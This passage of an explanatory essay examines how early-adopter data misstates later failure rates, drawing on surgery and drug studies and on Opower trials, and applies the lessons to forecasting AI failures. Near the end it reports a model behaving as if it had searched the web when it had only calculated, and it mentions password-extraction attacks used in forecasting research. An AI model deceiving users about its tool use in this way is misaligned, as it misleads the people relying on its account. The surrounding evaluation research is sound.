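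The cause of the rise within the trial hospitals is less clear. Medicare patients did not have to meet the trials' entry criteria, and many were probably older or sicker than trial patients. But ACAS had vetted individual surgeons, and a Medicare patient at the same hospital may have had a surgeon whom the trial had rejected or who had never applied. The 0.8 points are therefore closer to an upper limit on the effect of patient differences than to an estimate of it.

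Better patient records might not explain why outcomes differ between groups. Rothwell compares two trials of the blood thinner warfarin whose patients had fairly similar recorded characteristics, apart from their heart rhythm. Bleeding inside the skull was 19 times as common in one trial as in the other, even after adjustment for these characteristics and the intensity of treatment.

Rothwell also cites an analysis of 46 reports on the neck operation from the five years after ACAS. Operative mortality was eight times as high as in ACAS, and the combined risk of stroke and death was about three times as high. The figure for deaths is easier to trust, because the recorded risk of stroke depends heavily on whether a surgeon or a neurologist examines the patient afterwards. But ACAS had so few deaths that one more or fewer would have changed its death rate considerably.

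An AI company that first releases a system to carefully chosen organisations is in a similar position to the ACAS researchers. It could learn more by also measuring how often the system fails when ordinary staff at those organisations use it for ordinary work. That failure rate would correspond to the 1.4% in the table.

Requiring later users to prove their competence may only partly close the gap. In 2005, Medicare set standards for doctors who perform carotid stenting, which props the carotid artery open with a small mesh tube, but these standards were looser than those of the major trials. *Effectiveness of Transcarotid vs Transfemoral Carotid Stenting for Stroke Prevention* still found higher risks of stroke and death among Medicare patients than many trials had reported.

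### Patients whom drug trials leave out

In drug trials, the choice of patients often matters more than the choice of doctors. Rothwell cites a review of 214 trials of heart attack drugs. More than 60% of the trials excluded people over 75, who have more than half of all heart attacks.

Some trials also remove vulnerable patients just before the main phase begins. In two trials of the heart drug carvedilol, all patients first took the drug during a preliminary phase. The researchers then excluded 6% of eligible patients from one trial and 9% from the other, mainly because their heart failure had worsened or they had suffered other harm, in some cases fatal. Complication rates in both trials were much lower in the main phase than in the preliminary phase. This design creates survivorship bias, and an AI company would introduce the same bias if it dropped customers with failed pilots before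 calculating its failure rate.

### Spironolactone in Ontario

Spironolactone is an old, cheap drug that makes the kidneys keep potassium while getting rid of salt. In 1999 the RALES trial found that it reduced deaths among people with severe heart failure by about 30%. The main danger is that too much potassium in the blood can disturb the heartbeat and kill the patient. The risk is greater for people who also take ACE inhibitors, another standard treatment for heart failure.

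Severely high potassium was rare in RALES. *Hypotension and Renal Dysfunction* (Villacorta and Villacorta, 2017) reports that it affected 2% of patients on spironolactone and 1% of those on a placebo, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial's doctors checked patients' potassium and kidney function monthly for three months, every three months for the rest of the first year, and every six months after that.

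In *Rates of hyperkalemia after publication of the Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study*, Juurlink, Mamdani and colleagues (2004) linked prescriptions and hospital admissions for more than 1.3 million people aged 66 or over in Ontario, Canada. The figures below cover those who took ACE inhibitors and had recently been in hospital for heart failure.

| Per 1,000 patients | 1994 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
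| Spironolactone prescriptions | 34 | 149 |
| Hospital admissions for high potassium | 2.4 | 11.0 |
| Deaths associated with high potassium | 0.3 | 2.0 |

Juurlink and colleagues estimate that in 2001 there were 560 more admissions than earlier trends would have predicted, and 73 more deaths in hospital.

These rates cover all patients in the group, including those who never took spironolactone. Prescriptions rose 4.4-fold and admissions 4.6-fold. The risk to each person taking spironolactone hardly changed if the drug caused nearly all the admissions in both years, but it rose if some of the 1994 admissions had other causes.

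The risk seems to have been higher in Ontario than in the RALES trial. If each prescription represents one patient and the extra prescriptions caused all the extra admissions, there were 8.6 extra admissions for every 115 extra patients on the drug, or about 7.5 per 100. In RALES, spironolactone added about one case of severely high potassium per 100 patients. The comparison is rough because the RALES figure is for cases and the Ontario figure is for admissions, over different lengths of time. Doctors may also have started looking for high potassium more often.

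Juurlink and colleagues found no significant fall in deaths from all causes, but this is weak evidence that the drug had stopped working. The share of patients taking it had risen by only about 11.5 percentage points since 1994. Even if the drug reduced deaths among those additional patients by 30%, deaths in the whole group would have fallen by only about 3.5%, which would be easy to miss.

Part of the extra danger probably came from treating patients the trial had excluded. Villacorta and Villacorta cite a US study in which 31% of patients on spironolactone did not meet the RALES criteria, because their kidneys worked too poorly or their potassium was too high. They add that doctors sometimes prescribe more than the recommended dose. Juurlink and colleagues recommend closer blood monitoring and more careful prescribing.

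### The same drug in Tayside

The Canadian results surprised doctors in Tayside, a Scottish region whose health database covers about 400,000 people. In *Spironolactone use and renal toxicity*, Wei, Struthers and colleagues (2010) linked local prescriptions, blood tests and hospital admissions to see whether the same thing had happened there.

Between the first half of 1999 and the second half of 2001, the number of people on spironolactone doubled from 1,018 to 2,067. The number of potassium tests they had also doubled, from 5,246 to 10,534. Monitoring therefore kept pace with use, at about five tests per patient every six months in both periods.

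Hospital admissions for high potassium remained rare. Tayside had three between January and March 1995, two between October and December 2001, and three in 2007. The study found no significant trend. The University of Dundee's *Study offers reassurance on commonly prescribed drug* (2010) said that admissions "actually fell", which the paper does not show. The number of users only doubled after the trial, and with two or three admissions a quarter, a doubling in admissions could be hidden by chance.

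The blood tests provide stronger evidence. Among patients on ACE inhibitors who had recently been in hospital for heart failure, spironolactone use rose from 19.8 to 70.1 per 100 between early 1999 and late 2001. Severely high potassium fell from 9.9 to 6.9 per 100. Mildly high potassium became more common among people taking spironolactone, and Wei and colleagues think doctors noticed it and acted before it became dangerous. If so, in the terms used earlier for AI, errors increased but supervision stopped most of them from becoming uncaught failures.

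One doctor disputed this account in a published response. He objected that the Scottish patients included younger people and that the study adjusted little for other differences between patients. He also argued that the rate of high potassium varied so much between half-years that the choice of start and end dates could determine the result. Finally, he pointed out that in 2004 the health service began paying family doctors to do these blood tests, which could explain why testing increased.

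The payments cannot explain the doubling in tests by 2001, though they may well have contributed to the later rise. The objection about dates is stronger, and it makes the fall in severe cases less certain than the rise in prescribing.

The response also cited the Scottish paper's finding that 76% of the heart-failure patients who developed severely high potassium had at least one earlier kidney test result poor enough to exclude them from RALES. In Tayside too, most of the people harmed were people the trial would have excluded.

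Nobody assigned patients to more or less monitoring, so the two studies cannot show how much difference the monitoring made. Tom MacDonald, the senior author of the Scottish study, also credited lower doses. Local doctors already had a research interest in the drug and were giving it to a fifth of the heart-failure group before RALES appeared. Tayside may have done well partly because its doctors were early adopters.

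### Early users who were more likely to be harmed

COX-2 inhibitors, painkillers that came onto the market around 1999, were meant to cause less stomach bleeding than older anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen. The people most likely to bleed therefore had the best reason to switch.

In *Prescription channeling of COX-2 inhibitors and traditional nonselective nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs*, Moride, Ducruet and colleagues (2005) compared about 68,000 people in Quebec who received a COX-2 inhibitor in 2000 with about 12,000 who received only older drugs. The odds of getting a COX-2 inhibitor were 4.2 times as high for people aged 75 or over as for those under 55, and about 1.6 times as high for people who had previously taken medicine to protect their stomachs as for those who had not.

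Survivorship bias could add to this difference. People who bled on an older drug would tend to stop taking it, so its long-term users would mostly be those who could tolerate it. A simple comparison of bleeding rates would then make the new drugs look worse than they were. Moride and colleagues note that doctors and patients had submitted many reports blaming COX-2 inhibitors for harm, although randomised trials had found them easier on the stomach.

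One of the co-authors worked for Pharmacia, which sold one of the drugs, but British data support the finding. *Application of a propensity score to adjust for channelling bias with NSAIDs* (2004) found that patients on newer drugs were older and more likely to have had stomach trouble. Once the researchers adjusted for such differences, the bleeding risk with COX-2 inhibitors was 0.36 times the risk with older drugs. The 95% confidence interval was 0.14 to 0.97, so the true benefit could be very large or very small.

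This pattern did not appear everywhere. Moride and colleagues mention a US study of older patients in which many people without risk factors got the new drugs and many with risk factors did not.

In the United States, the drugs soon spread to people who needed them less. According to *National Trends in Cyclooxygenase-2 Inhibitor Use Since Market Release*, the share of the lowest-risk patients who received a COX-2 inhibitor rose from 12% in 1999 to 35% in 2002. A study of 37,957 older people in Pennsylvania, summarised by the US health research agency AHRQ, found that doctors' preferences at first explained about twice as much of the prescribing as patients' characteristics did, and more than ten times as much two years later. As the average user became less prone to stomach bleeding, the rate of bleeding per user should have fallen even though the drugs hadn't changed.

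But users at high risk of one harm may not be at high risk of another. The manufacturer of rofecoxib, a COX-2 inhibitor, withdrew it in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks. AHRQ describes a survey in which people on COX-2 inhibitors were slightly less likely to smoke than people on other anti-inflammatory drugs, and about equally likely to be obese. Studies that ignored a set of such differences slightly underestimated the drugs' link with heart attacks. Early data on these drugs could therefore overstate the risk to the stomach and understate the risk to the heart.

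Early records of AI deployments could be misleading in the same way. A company with chaotic accounts might be among the first to buy an AI bookkeeping agent, and would see more errors than a well-organised company that bought it later. The first company's experience would not show at which of the two the agent was more likely to leak data.

### Surgeons' first keyhole operations

In the late 1980s, surgeons began removing gallbladders through small cuts, using a camera and long instruments. Patients recovered faster, but surgeons had to work from a flat image and could no longer feel the tissue with their hands. The mistake they feared most was damaging the bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the gut.

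*Complications of laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (1993) surveyed US hospitals about 77,604 keyhole gallbladder removals and found that the bile duct was damaged in 0.6% of them. *The Revolution in Surgery That Saves Millions of Lives* puts the rate in traditional open operations at less than 0.2%. The surgeons using the keyhole technique were experienced, but most had learned it in courses of one to three days and then gone back to work without structured supervision.

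Surgeons' results improved with practice. Gibbs and Auerbach, in *Learning Curves for New Procedures*, describe a study of more than 8,000 operations with 15 bile duct injuries. A statistical model in the study predicted that 90% of injuries would occur in a surgeon's first 30 operations. In a Belgian survey, surgeons who had done fewer than 50 operations injured the duct in 1.3% of cases, compared with 0.35% for more experienced surgeons. Part of this difference could be because surgeons with poor results stopped doing the operation.

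The overall rate depends on what share of operations beginners perform. At the Belgian rates, it would be about 0.8% if beginners did half the operations and about 0.4% if they did a tenth. Early results would therefore make the operation look about twice as dangerous as it would be later. But each new surgeon's first patients would still face the 1.3% risk unless training improved.

Better training seems to have helped. Gibbs and Auerbach describe a Japanese study in which eight surgeons did ten supervised operations as part of their training, while another eight had only two observed sessions. In the 21 months after training, major complications occurred in 0.5% of the first group's operations and 2% of the second's. By about 2000, trainee surgeons in the United States typically did more than 50 of these operations before they qualified. But the skill did not carry over fully to other keyhole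 operations. Surgeons needed roughly 15 to 20 operations to become proficient at removing gallbladders, and another 25 to 30 for an acid reflux operation, even though most had already learned basic keyhole technique.

Long-term data are less clear. In *Outcome trends and safety measures after 30 years of laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (2018), Pucher, Brunt and colleagues found that the average reported rate of bile duct injury fell from 0.69% in 1994–1999 to 0.22% in 2010–2014. The trend disappeared when they adjusted for differences between the studies, and a national survey in Japan found little change over a decade. Pucher and colleagues also excluded studies that explicitly described surgeons' early experience, so their review was not designed to measure the first part of the learning curve.

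Poor records can also make a new technique look more dangerous than it is. In Ontario, recorded bile duct injuries rose from 0.3% to 0.9% of gallbladder removals between 1989–90 and 1993–94, as keyhole surgery replaced the open operation. Taylor (1998), in *Common bile duct injury during laparoscopic cholecystectomy in Ontario*, examined a sample of the hospital records and estimated that only about 10% of the recorded injuries mattered to the patient. Most of the others were small tears in the gallbladder, which the surgeon was removing anyway, but the hospitals' codes did not distinguish these tears from serious damage.

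Taylor's figures imply about 1.2 serious injuries per 1,000 operations, compared with about 6 per 1,000 in national studies from Denmark and Norway. His estimate may be too low because the hospitals chose which records to send him and he was a surgeon in the same field. He acknowledges both limitations.

### The direction and size of the error

Where the studies give comparable rates, the early figure was usually wrong by a factor of between two and four, but the direction varied.

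| Early and later use | Early rate | Later rate | Error in the early rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neck operation: deaths in NASCET and under Medicare | 0.6% | 1.4–2.5% | 2.3 to 4.2 times too low |
| Spironolactone in Tayside: severely high potassium before and after wider use | 9.9% | 6.9% | 1.4 times too high |
| Keyhole surgery in Belgium: bile duct injuries before and after 50 operations | 1.3% | 0.35% | 3.7 times too high |

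Other comparisons would widen the range. ACAS understated later deaths from the neck operation by a factor of 14 to 25, and the rough calculation for Ontario suggests that RALES understated the added risk of spironolactone by a factor of about seven. The COX-2 studies show that early users had a higher risk of bleeding, but they do not give the rates for early and later users needed to calculate the size of the error.

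Knowing why people were first helps to predict whether early results will understate or overstate a treatment's risks. Trials that chose skilled surgeons or healthier patients made treatments look too safe. Early use made treatments look too dangerous when the first patients were those in greatest need or the first surgeons were still learning. Rothwell concludes that risks are usually lower in trials than in ordinary practice because of careful patient selection, specialist hospitals and close monitoring, though he acknowledges that trials of new treatments can overstate risk because they often involve very ill patients.

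Caution about early evidence can also do harm. Warfarin caused far fewer complications in trials of people with an irregular heartbeat than in routine use. Rothwell argues that doctors' resulting doubts are partly why they fail to prescribe it to many people who would benefit, especially older people.

These treatments are also a selected sample. Researchers have more reason to write about a treatment whose risks changed as it spread than about one whose risks stayed the same. The Tayside researchers did their study because the Canadian one puzzled them, and Pucher and colleagues found signs of publication bias in reports of bile duct injuries. The typical error may therefore be smaller than in these well-known cases, and counting the cases in each direction cannot establish which is more common.

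## Statistical correction and its limits

A developer who knows roughly how later users will differ from early ones can sometimes correct the early failure rate before they arrive. The usual method is reweighting, which recomputes an average so that each group counts in proportion to its share of the target population instead of its share of the data. Pollsters do the same when too few young people answer a survey.

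### Reweighting step by step

The developer first chooses the target population, such as next year's customers, and divides the early data into groups. The developer then calculates each group's failure rate and averages these rates, weighting each by the group's share of the target population.

Suppose the early record of the invented AI agent contains 1,000 tasks. Experts did 800 of them and had 4 uncaught failures (0.5%), while novices did 200 and had 18 (9%). The raw failure rate is 2.2%. If experts will do only 20% of later tasks, the developer can reweight the early rates to get 0.2 × 0.5% + 0.8 × 9%, or 7.3%, without observing any later failures. This matches the true later rate in the example.

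The developer did need to know the later shares, which may be hard to forecast. In this example, the failure rate rises by 0.85 percentage points for every 10 percentage points of use that shift from experts to novices. A developer who is unsure of the future mix can therefore report the failure rate for several possible mixes.

Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise, because it then depends mostly on the 200 novice tasks. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 10.5%. If the 1,000 early tasks had matched the later mix, the interval would have run from about 5.7% to 8.9%.

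Degtiar and Rose (2021) note in *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* that this method needs only summary figures for each group, but groups soon become empty when an analyst divides the data by many traits. Five levels of expertise, ten occupations, four levels of stakes and three levels of supervision make 600 groups, so 1,000 tasks would average fewer than two per group. Using fewer groups avoids this problem but can leave some of the bias.

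With many traits, analysts usually weight individual tasks instead. They combine the early tasks with a sample of later ones, for which they need to know only the traits, and estimate π(*x*), the probability that a task with traits *x* comes from the early record. The failure rate is then

*R* = Σ *w*ᵢ*y*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ, with *w*ᵢ = 1/π(*x*ᵢ)

The sums run over the early tasks, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if task *i* ended in an uncaught failure and 0 otherwise.

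Inverse-probability weights give the failure rate for early and later use combined. If the developer adds 1,000 later tasks to the example, π is 0.8 for experts and 0.2 for novices, and the formula gives 4.75%, halfway between 2.2% and 7.3%. The rate for later use alone requires a different weight, (1 − π)/π, the inverse odds. Each expert task then counts as a quarter of a task and each novice task as four, which gives 73 failures in 1,000 tasks, or 7.3%. *Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects* (2016) suggests inverse odds for pilot studies that will decide whether the people left out of the pilot get the same intervention, and an early AI release is often such a pilot.

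Some weights can become extreme. If only 1% of the court filings in the combined data came from early users, each early filing would count 99 times, and one more or one fewer failure could change the result considerably. Analysts sometimes cap such weights, but Degtiar and Rose point out that this changes the population the estimate describes. They also advise analysts to look for traits that affect the outcome, not just those that best separate the two populations. For instance, early and later users might have different email providers, but weighting by email provider would add noise without correcting anything.

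### What reweighting assumes

Reweighting gives the right answer only under two conditions. Overlap is the condition that every kind of user and setting in the target population also occurs in the early data. In symbols, for every combination of traits *x*,

if P(*x* | later) > 0, then P(*x* | early) > 0

Overlap can fail when a sample excludes some kinds of use entirely. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, used a sample of ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often new models would misbehave. The sample left out ChatGPT Enterprise customers, developers who build on OpenAI's models, users of the coding agent Codex, and all conversations with attached files. Reweighting could not turn this sample into a forecast for a law firm whose staff mostly upload contracts, because it contains no conversations with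 attached files to weight.

The equal-risk condition is that early and later users with the same measured traits have the same chance of failure:

P(failure | *x*, early) = P(failure | *x*, later)

This condition fails if the two groups differ in a relevant way that nobody measured. For example, lawyers who sought out a coding agent early may check its work more carefully than lawyers who got it later in a firm-wide rollout, even if both groups have the same experience and use it for the same task. If later novices in the invented example fail in 13.5% of tasks instead of 9%, the true overall rate is 10.9%, and the reweighted figure of 7.3% is too low.

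Degtiar and Rose add that the treatment and the way researchers measure its outcome must be the same in both populations. For an AI system, this means the same model and the same chance that a failure gets recorded. In the earlier example where novices rarely report errors, reweighting the reports would correctly predict that the number of reports will fall, but would not show that uncaught failures will rise.

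A developer can check overlap by counting how many early tasks fall into each group. The equal-risk condition is harder to check because the early data contain no later users. Once some later users arrive, the developer can compare their failure rate in each group with the rate for early users. Degtiar and Rose describe several tests of this kind and note that any difference suggests an unmeasured trait, although a violation of another assumption could also cause the difference.

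### A test with 111 energy-saving trials

Researchers can seldom check how well such a correction worked, because they rarely have good data from both early and later sites. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) examines an exception, a programme run by the US company Opower, which sends households letters comparing their electricity use with their neighbours' and suggesting ways to save. Fifty-eight electricity companies had tried the letters by February 2013, in 111 randomised trials with 8.6 million households.

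The trials avoided several of the usual difficulties. Each had a control group, so it gave a reliable estimate of the savings at its own site. Households received the letters unless they opted out, and only about 0.6% opted out in the first year, so the results did not depend on which households were keen. The letters also varied little from site to site. The main differences were in which electricity companies took part first and which of their customers they chose.

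Allcott used detailed records on 508,000 households at the first ten sites to predict the savings at the next 101. He began with 12 household traits and kept the four that clearly affected savings: electricity use compared with neighbours', electric heating, a swimming pool, and home size. He made one prediction by reweighting the early households so that their average traits matched those at the later sites, and another by assuming that savings vary linearly with each trait.

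| | Average saving in the first year |
|---|---|
| First ten sites, measured | 1.67% |
| Later 101 sites, predicted by reweighting | 1.66% |
| Later 101 sites, predicted by the straight-line method | 1.92% |
| Later 101 sites, measured | 1.26% |

The predictions were about 0.4 and 0.7 percentage points too high, overstating the savings by roughly a third and a half, respectively. Allcott estimated that for a nationwide programme, the error would be worth $560 million to $920 million in the first year.

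Correcting for household traits did not help. Reweighting left the estimate almost unchanged, and the linear method moved it further from the truth. Homes with electric heating saved about one percentage point more than others, and they made up 28% of homes at the later sites but only 12% at the early ones. The linear method therefore predicted larger savings at the later sites, but other differences between the sites made savings there smaller. The predictions for individual later sites did not correlate with the actual results.

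Allcott knew only the average traits of households at the later sites, which limited the methods he could use. To test whether fuller household data would have helped, he predicted the result at each of the first ten sites from the other nine. More flexible methods reduced the typical error by only about 5%, so better data would probably not have solved the problem.

### Why the first sites did better

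Part of the explanation is that electricity companies chose their most promising customers first. Many began with households that use a lot of electricity, because they have more to save. When a company added another group, the savings were on average 0.09 points lower than in its previous group.

Companies in wealthier and more environmentally minded areas were also more likely to adopt the programme early, and their customers responded more strongly to it. For-profit companies tended to wait until others had shown that the letters worked, and their customers saved less, perhaps because they paid less attention to letters from the company. According to Allcott, the early companies had little idea of where the programme would work best, so this part of the bias was unintentional.

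Savings fell by about 0.17 points for each year later that a site started. The company traits that Allcott could measure explained just under a third of this decline, which suggests that the equal-risk condition failed. Overlap also failed, because 61 of the 101 later sites fell outside the range of the first ten on a score that combined the company traits. The predictions for these 61 sites had larger errors.

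A similar bias could affect estimates of how often AI agents fail. A firm whose managers are enthusiastic about AI may adopt an agent early and also give its staff time to learn how to check the agent's work. If the developer records each user's job and experience but not the managers' attitude, reweighting will treat these staff as typical of people with the same job and experience at other firms.

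Allcott recognised that early sites may not always do better, because an innovative organisation may already have several good programmes, which leaves a new one less to achieve. Households that have insulated their homes, for example, save less by turning down the heating. The bias from company ownership also reversed over time in the Opower results. For-profit companies were rare among the first partners, but by 2013 they made up 74% of partners, compared with 15% of other large electricity companies. Their customers responded less, which made the existing sites understate the savings elsewhere, although other differences more than cancelled this out.

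Adding more early sites would have been a poor way to correct the bias. When Allcott predicted the average for all 111 sites by adding sites in the order they joined, the error did not approach that of a random selection until only 10 to 30 sites remained. Adjusting for company traits was unreliable with fewer than about 25 sites. He suggests choosing sites at random from the target population where possible, or making a special effort to recruit reluctant ones. He also cites the carotid surgery trials as an example of unrepresentative sites.

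### When some later uses are new

Reweighting gives no estimate for uses that never occurred in the early data, but a developer can still calculate limits on the overall failure rate. Suppose 30% of later use has no early counterpart, and the other 70% fails 2% of the time. The overall failure rate is then 1.4% (0.7 × 2%) if the new uses never fail, and 31.4% if they always fail. More early data of the same kind would not narrow this range, because its width is the share of use that is new.

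Such a range is too wide to support most decisions. Sensitivity analysis narrows it by adding an explicit assumption, then shows how the result changes as that assumption varies.

| Assumption about the new uses | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 1.4% to 31.4% |
| They fail at most ten times as often as the familiar uses | 1.4% to 7.4% |
| They fail at most five times as often | 1.4% to 4.4% |
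| They fail at least as often, and at most five times as often | 2% to 4.4% |

The developer can also work backwards from a decision. If it would delay the release at an overall failure rate of 5%, the new uses would have to fail 12% of the time to cause a delay, six times as often as the familiar ones. People who know the new uses can then judge whether 12% is plausible, which is easier than guessing the rate itself. They may well find it plausible if the new uses include patients' medicines and the familiar ones are mostly emails.

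*Efficient Generalization and Transportation* (2023) recommends sensitivity analysis when any condition for applying results to another population, including the equal-risk condition, is likely to fail.

*Efficient Generalization and Transportation* also describes one way to do it. In the example of experts and novices, if later users in each group could fail from half to twice as often as early ones, the reweighted rate of 7.3% becomes a range from 3.65% to 14.6%.

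Past errors offer a rough guide to how wide the assumption should be. The Opower predictions were off by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.5 after adjustment, and the early rates in the medical comparisons were usually off by a factor of two to four. The medical figures may be too pessimistic here because they include differences that reweighting might have removed.

When overlap fails badly, Degtiar and Rose list other options, such as running a new study or narrowing the claim to a population the data cover. For example, a bank could report a failure rate only for customers who ask about their own accounts in English, and make no claim about mortgage advice. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that regulators should require developers to state such limits, including the tasks, populations, languages, tools and model versions covered, and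 to provide evidence connecting their tests to those conditions.

### Failures that nobody has seen yet

If no group has had a failure, reweighting gives a rate of zero whatever the weights. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/*n*, which is more informative, but the limit holds only if later use has the same mix as the early record.

A change in the mix of users can raise this limit considerably. Suppose experts did 2,400 tasks and novices did 600, all without a serious failure. If the mix stays the same, the limit is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. But the record is also compatible with experts never failing and novices failing in 0.5% of their tasks (3/600). If novices do 80% of later tasks, the overall rate could be 0.4%, four times the original limit.

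In general, the limit for a new mix is

3/*n* × the largest value of *q*/*s*

where *q* is a group's share of later use and *s* is its share of early use. In the example, the largest value is 0.8/0.2, or 4. A group that grows from 1% of use to 20% would raise the limit 20-fold. For a group with no early use, the ratio is infinite, and the record sets no useful limit at all.

The uses also have to be independent. If 30 companies each run the same task 100 times, the 3,000 results may provide little more evidence than 30 would, because an agent that handles a company's files correctly once will probably do so again.

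### Forecasting rare AI failures

Even a very low failure rate can produce many failures when millions of people use a system. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the number of failures by multiplying the measured failure rate by the expected number of uses. At one failure in 100,000 uses, a billion uses would produce about 10,000 failures. The paper calls this a first approximation because it assumes that uses are independent and conditions stay fixed.

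A harder problem is to forecast failures that did not occur in testing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, do this by measuring how close each test prompt comes to causing one. A model may refuse a dangerous request every time a tester tries it and still have a small probability, *p*, of answering. The researchers convert *p* to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), and look at the ten highest scores. At this end of the scale, the scores tend to follow a straight line:

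log *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

Here *S*(ψ) is the fraction of prompts that score above ψ, and *a* and *b* are fitted to the data. The researchers can extend the line to estimate, from a test of 1,000 prompts, the score that only one prompt in 100,000 would exceed.

Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. But they assume that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution, and they did not study what happens when users change.

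The forecast can fail even if users stay the same. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested it on prompts labelled toxic in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven models, the forecast was too low for the worst prompts.

One possible reason is that a small test can miss a rare kind of prompt. In another of their experiments, users try to make a model reveal a password, and 0.32% of the prompts are especially effective attacks. A test of 44 prompts usually contains none of these attacks, while a deployment with 891 prompts usually contains at least one. The scores of ordinary prompts are then a poor guide to how the model will respond to the attacks.

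Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to make its worst failures easier to forecast. In the password experiment, this reduced the squared error of the forecast about 60-fold. The training worked almost as well when the test contained only the mildest kind of prompt and the deployment contained the other kinds. But it required samples of the deployment prompts, which a developer may not have before the later users arrive.

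*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) presents a method for estimating how often a model fails on a given prompt. The method compares a model before and after safety training, then exaggerates the difference in the unsafe direction until failures are common enough to measure. It uses those failures to calculate how often the original models would fail. In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. The method could estimate rates as low as one in 100,000 from about 1,000 labelled replies, when it might otherwise take hundreds of thousands.

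A developer could use such estimates as the group rates when reweighting. That would help with groups that had no failures in the early record, as long as the developer knew what those groups were likely to ask. The method does not estimate how many later users will send each kind of prompt.

### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues make the forecasts that come closest to ordinary use. They take real conversations with an existing model, remove its last reply, and have the new model write a replacement. Another model then checks the replacement for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool. The new model's forecast rate for each kind is the share of replacements that show it.

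Across 60 forecasts for three GPT-5-series models, predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue, partly because many rates barely changed. The largest error was for a model using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, which happened 21 times as often as predicted. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product.

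Changes in the conversations had a smaller effect. The researchers measured this effect by running GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own users and from users of the previous model. They estimate that if the simulation had matched the real product perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The two models were released only months apart, so this comparison covers a modest change in use.

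Forecasts based on older WildChat conversations, from 2023 and 2024, were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent ChatGPT conversations. This loss of accuracy is fairly small considering how much chatbot use had changed. But WildChat users had agreed to publish their conversations in return for free access, so the difference may reflect the kind of people who used it as well as the age of the conversations.

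Very rare failures are still hard to find this way. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. For a sample of about 700,000, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit on the failure rate of about one in 230,000, but only if the auditors would notice a single failure. Williams and colleagues assumed they would need ten examples to recognise a new kind of misbehaviour, and allowed for up to ten new kinds, which raised their limit to about one in 35,000.

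None of these methods by itself corrects for a change of users. Williams and colleagues say their forecasts apply to the traffic they sampled. A developer could reweight the replayed conversations towards those expected from newcomers, but only if the sample already included similar conversations. Like other tests on saved requests, the method misses any change in how people write to the new model. It forecasts the model's errors but not how many of them later users will catch.

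## Testing with the people who will use the system later

Reweighting assumes that later users will behave like early users with the same measured traits. A developer can avoid relying on that assumption by recruiting people like the later users before a wide release and recording what they do.

Drug companies in the United States test a prescription drug with its likely future users when they want to sell it without a prescription. Moving to non-prescription sale resembles the wider release of an AI system. A doctor decides who gets a prescription drug, explains how to take it and can check on the patient afterwards. Once the drug is on a supermarket shelf, anyone can buy it without this supervision.

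When a company applies to sell a prescription drug without a prescription, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, usually has years of evidence from patients who were prescribed it. But according to the FDA's *Prescription-to-Nonprescription (Rx-to-OTC) Switches*, the company must also provide data showing that consumers can understand how to use the drug safely and effectively without a health professional's supervision.

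### Three kinds of consumer study

| Study | Participants | What researchers measure | Error it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label comprehension | The general public, including people who read poorly | Answers to questions about the label | Misunderstanding the instructions |
| Self-selection | People who might want the drug, often with extra people who should not take it | Whether each person decides correctly about their own case | Understanding the label but misjudging whether the drug is suitable |
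| Actual use | People who choose to buy the drug in a realistic setting | How much they take, for how long, and whether they stop when they should | Choosing correctly but using the drug wrongly |

In a comprehension study, participants keep the drug's label in front of them and answer questions about imaginary people, such as whether a pregnant woman may take the drug. The FDA's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) advises companies to include people who have no interest in the drug. It also advises them to test participants' reading directly, because years of education don't reliably show how well someone reads. The FDA warns that the results do not predict how people will use the drug.

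The FDA's *Self-Selection Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2013) recommends that these studies start with an open question, such as "Is it okay for you to use this medication?", and ask about medical history only afterwards. Someone who had just answered a question about diabetes might guess that diabetes affects whether they can use the drug. For the same reason, advertisements for the study should not describe the drug.

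In an actual-use study, participants buy a drug in a shop-like setting, take it home, and report what they did in diaries or follow-up surveys. *The Effectiveness of Nonprescription Drug Labels in the United States* (Catlin and Brass, 2018) gives the example of omeprazole, a heartburn drug. In a comprehension study, 95% of participants understood that the dose was one tablet, and 91% understood that they should take it for 14 days in a row. In an actual-use study, 19% did not meet all six of the label's conditions for taking the drug, and 21% did not follow the recommended course.

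### Why lovastatin failed three times

Statins lower cholesterol and help prevent heart attacks. The drug company Merck tried three times to get approval to sell one of them, lovastatin, without a prescription. Its later applications were for men aged 45 or over and women aged 55 or over with moderately high LDL ("bad") cholesterol and other risk factors for heart disease. Buyers would have to know their cholesterol level, count their risk factors and check that no other condition or medicine ruled the drug out.

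More than 90% of people in a comprehension study understood individual facts about lovastatin, such as what it treats and how often to take it. But Catlin and Brass report that in an actual-use study, only 3 of the 209 people who believed they could start taking the drug immediately met every condition on the label. Many of the others may have been in little danger, since small departures from a label often make no medical difference.

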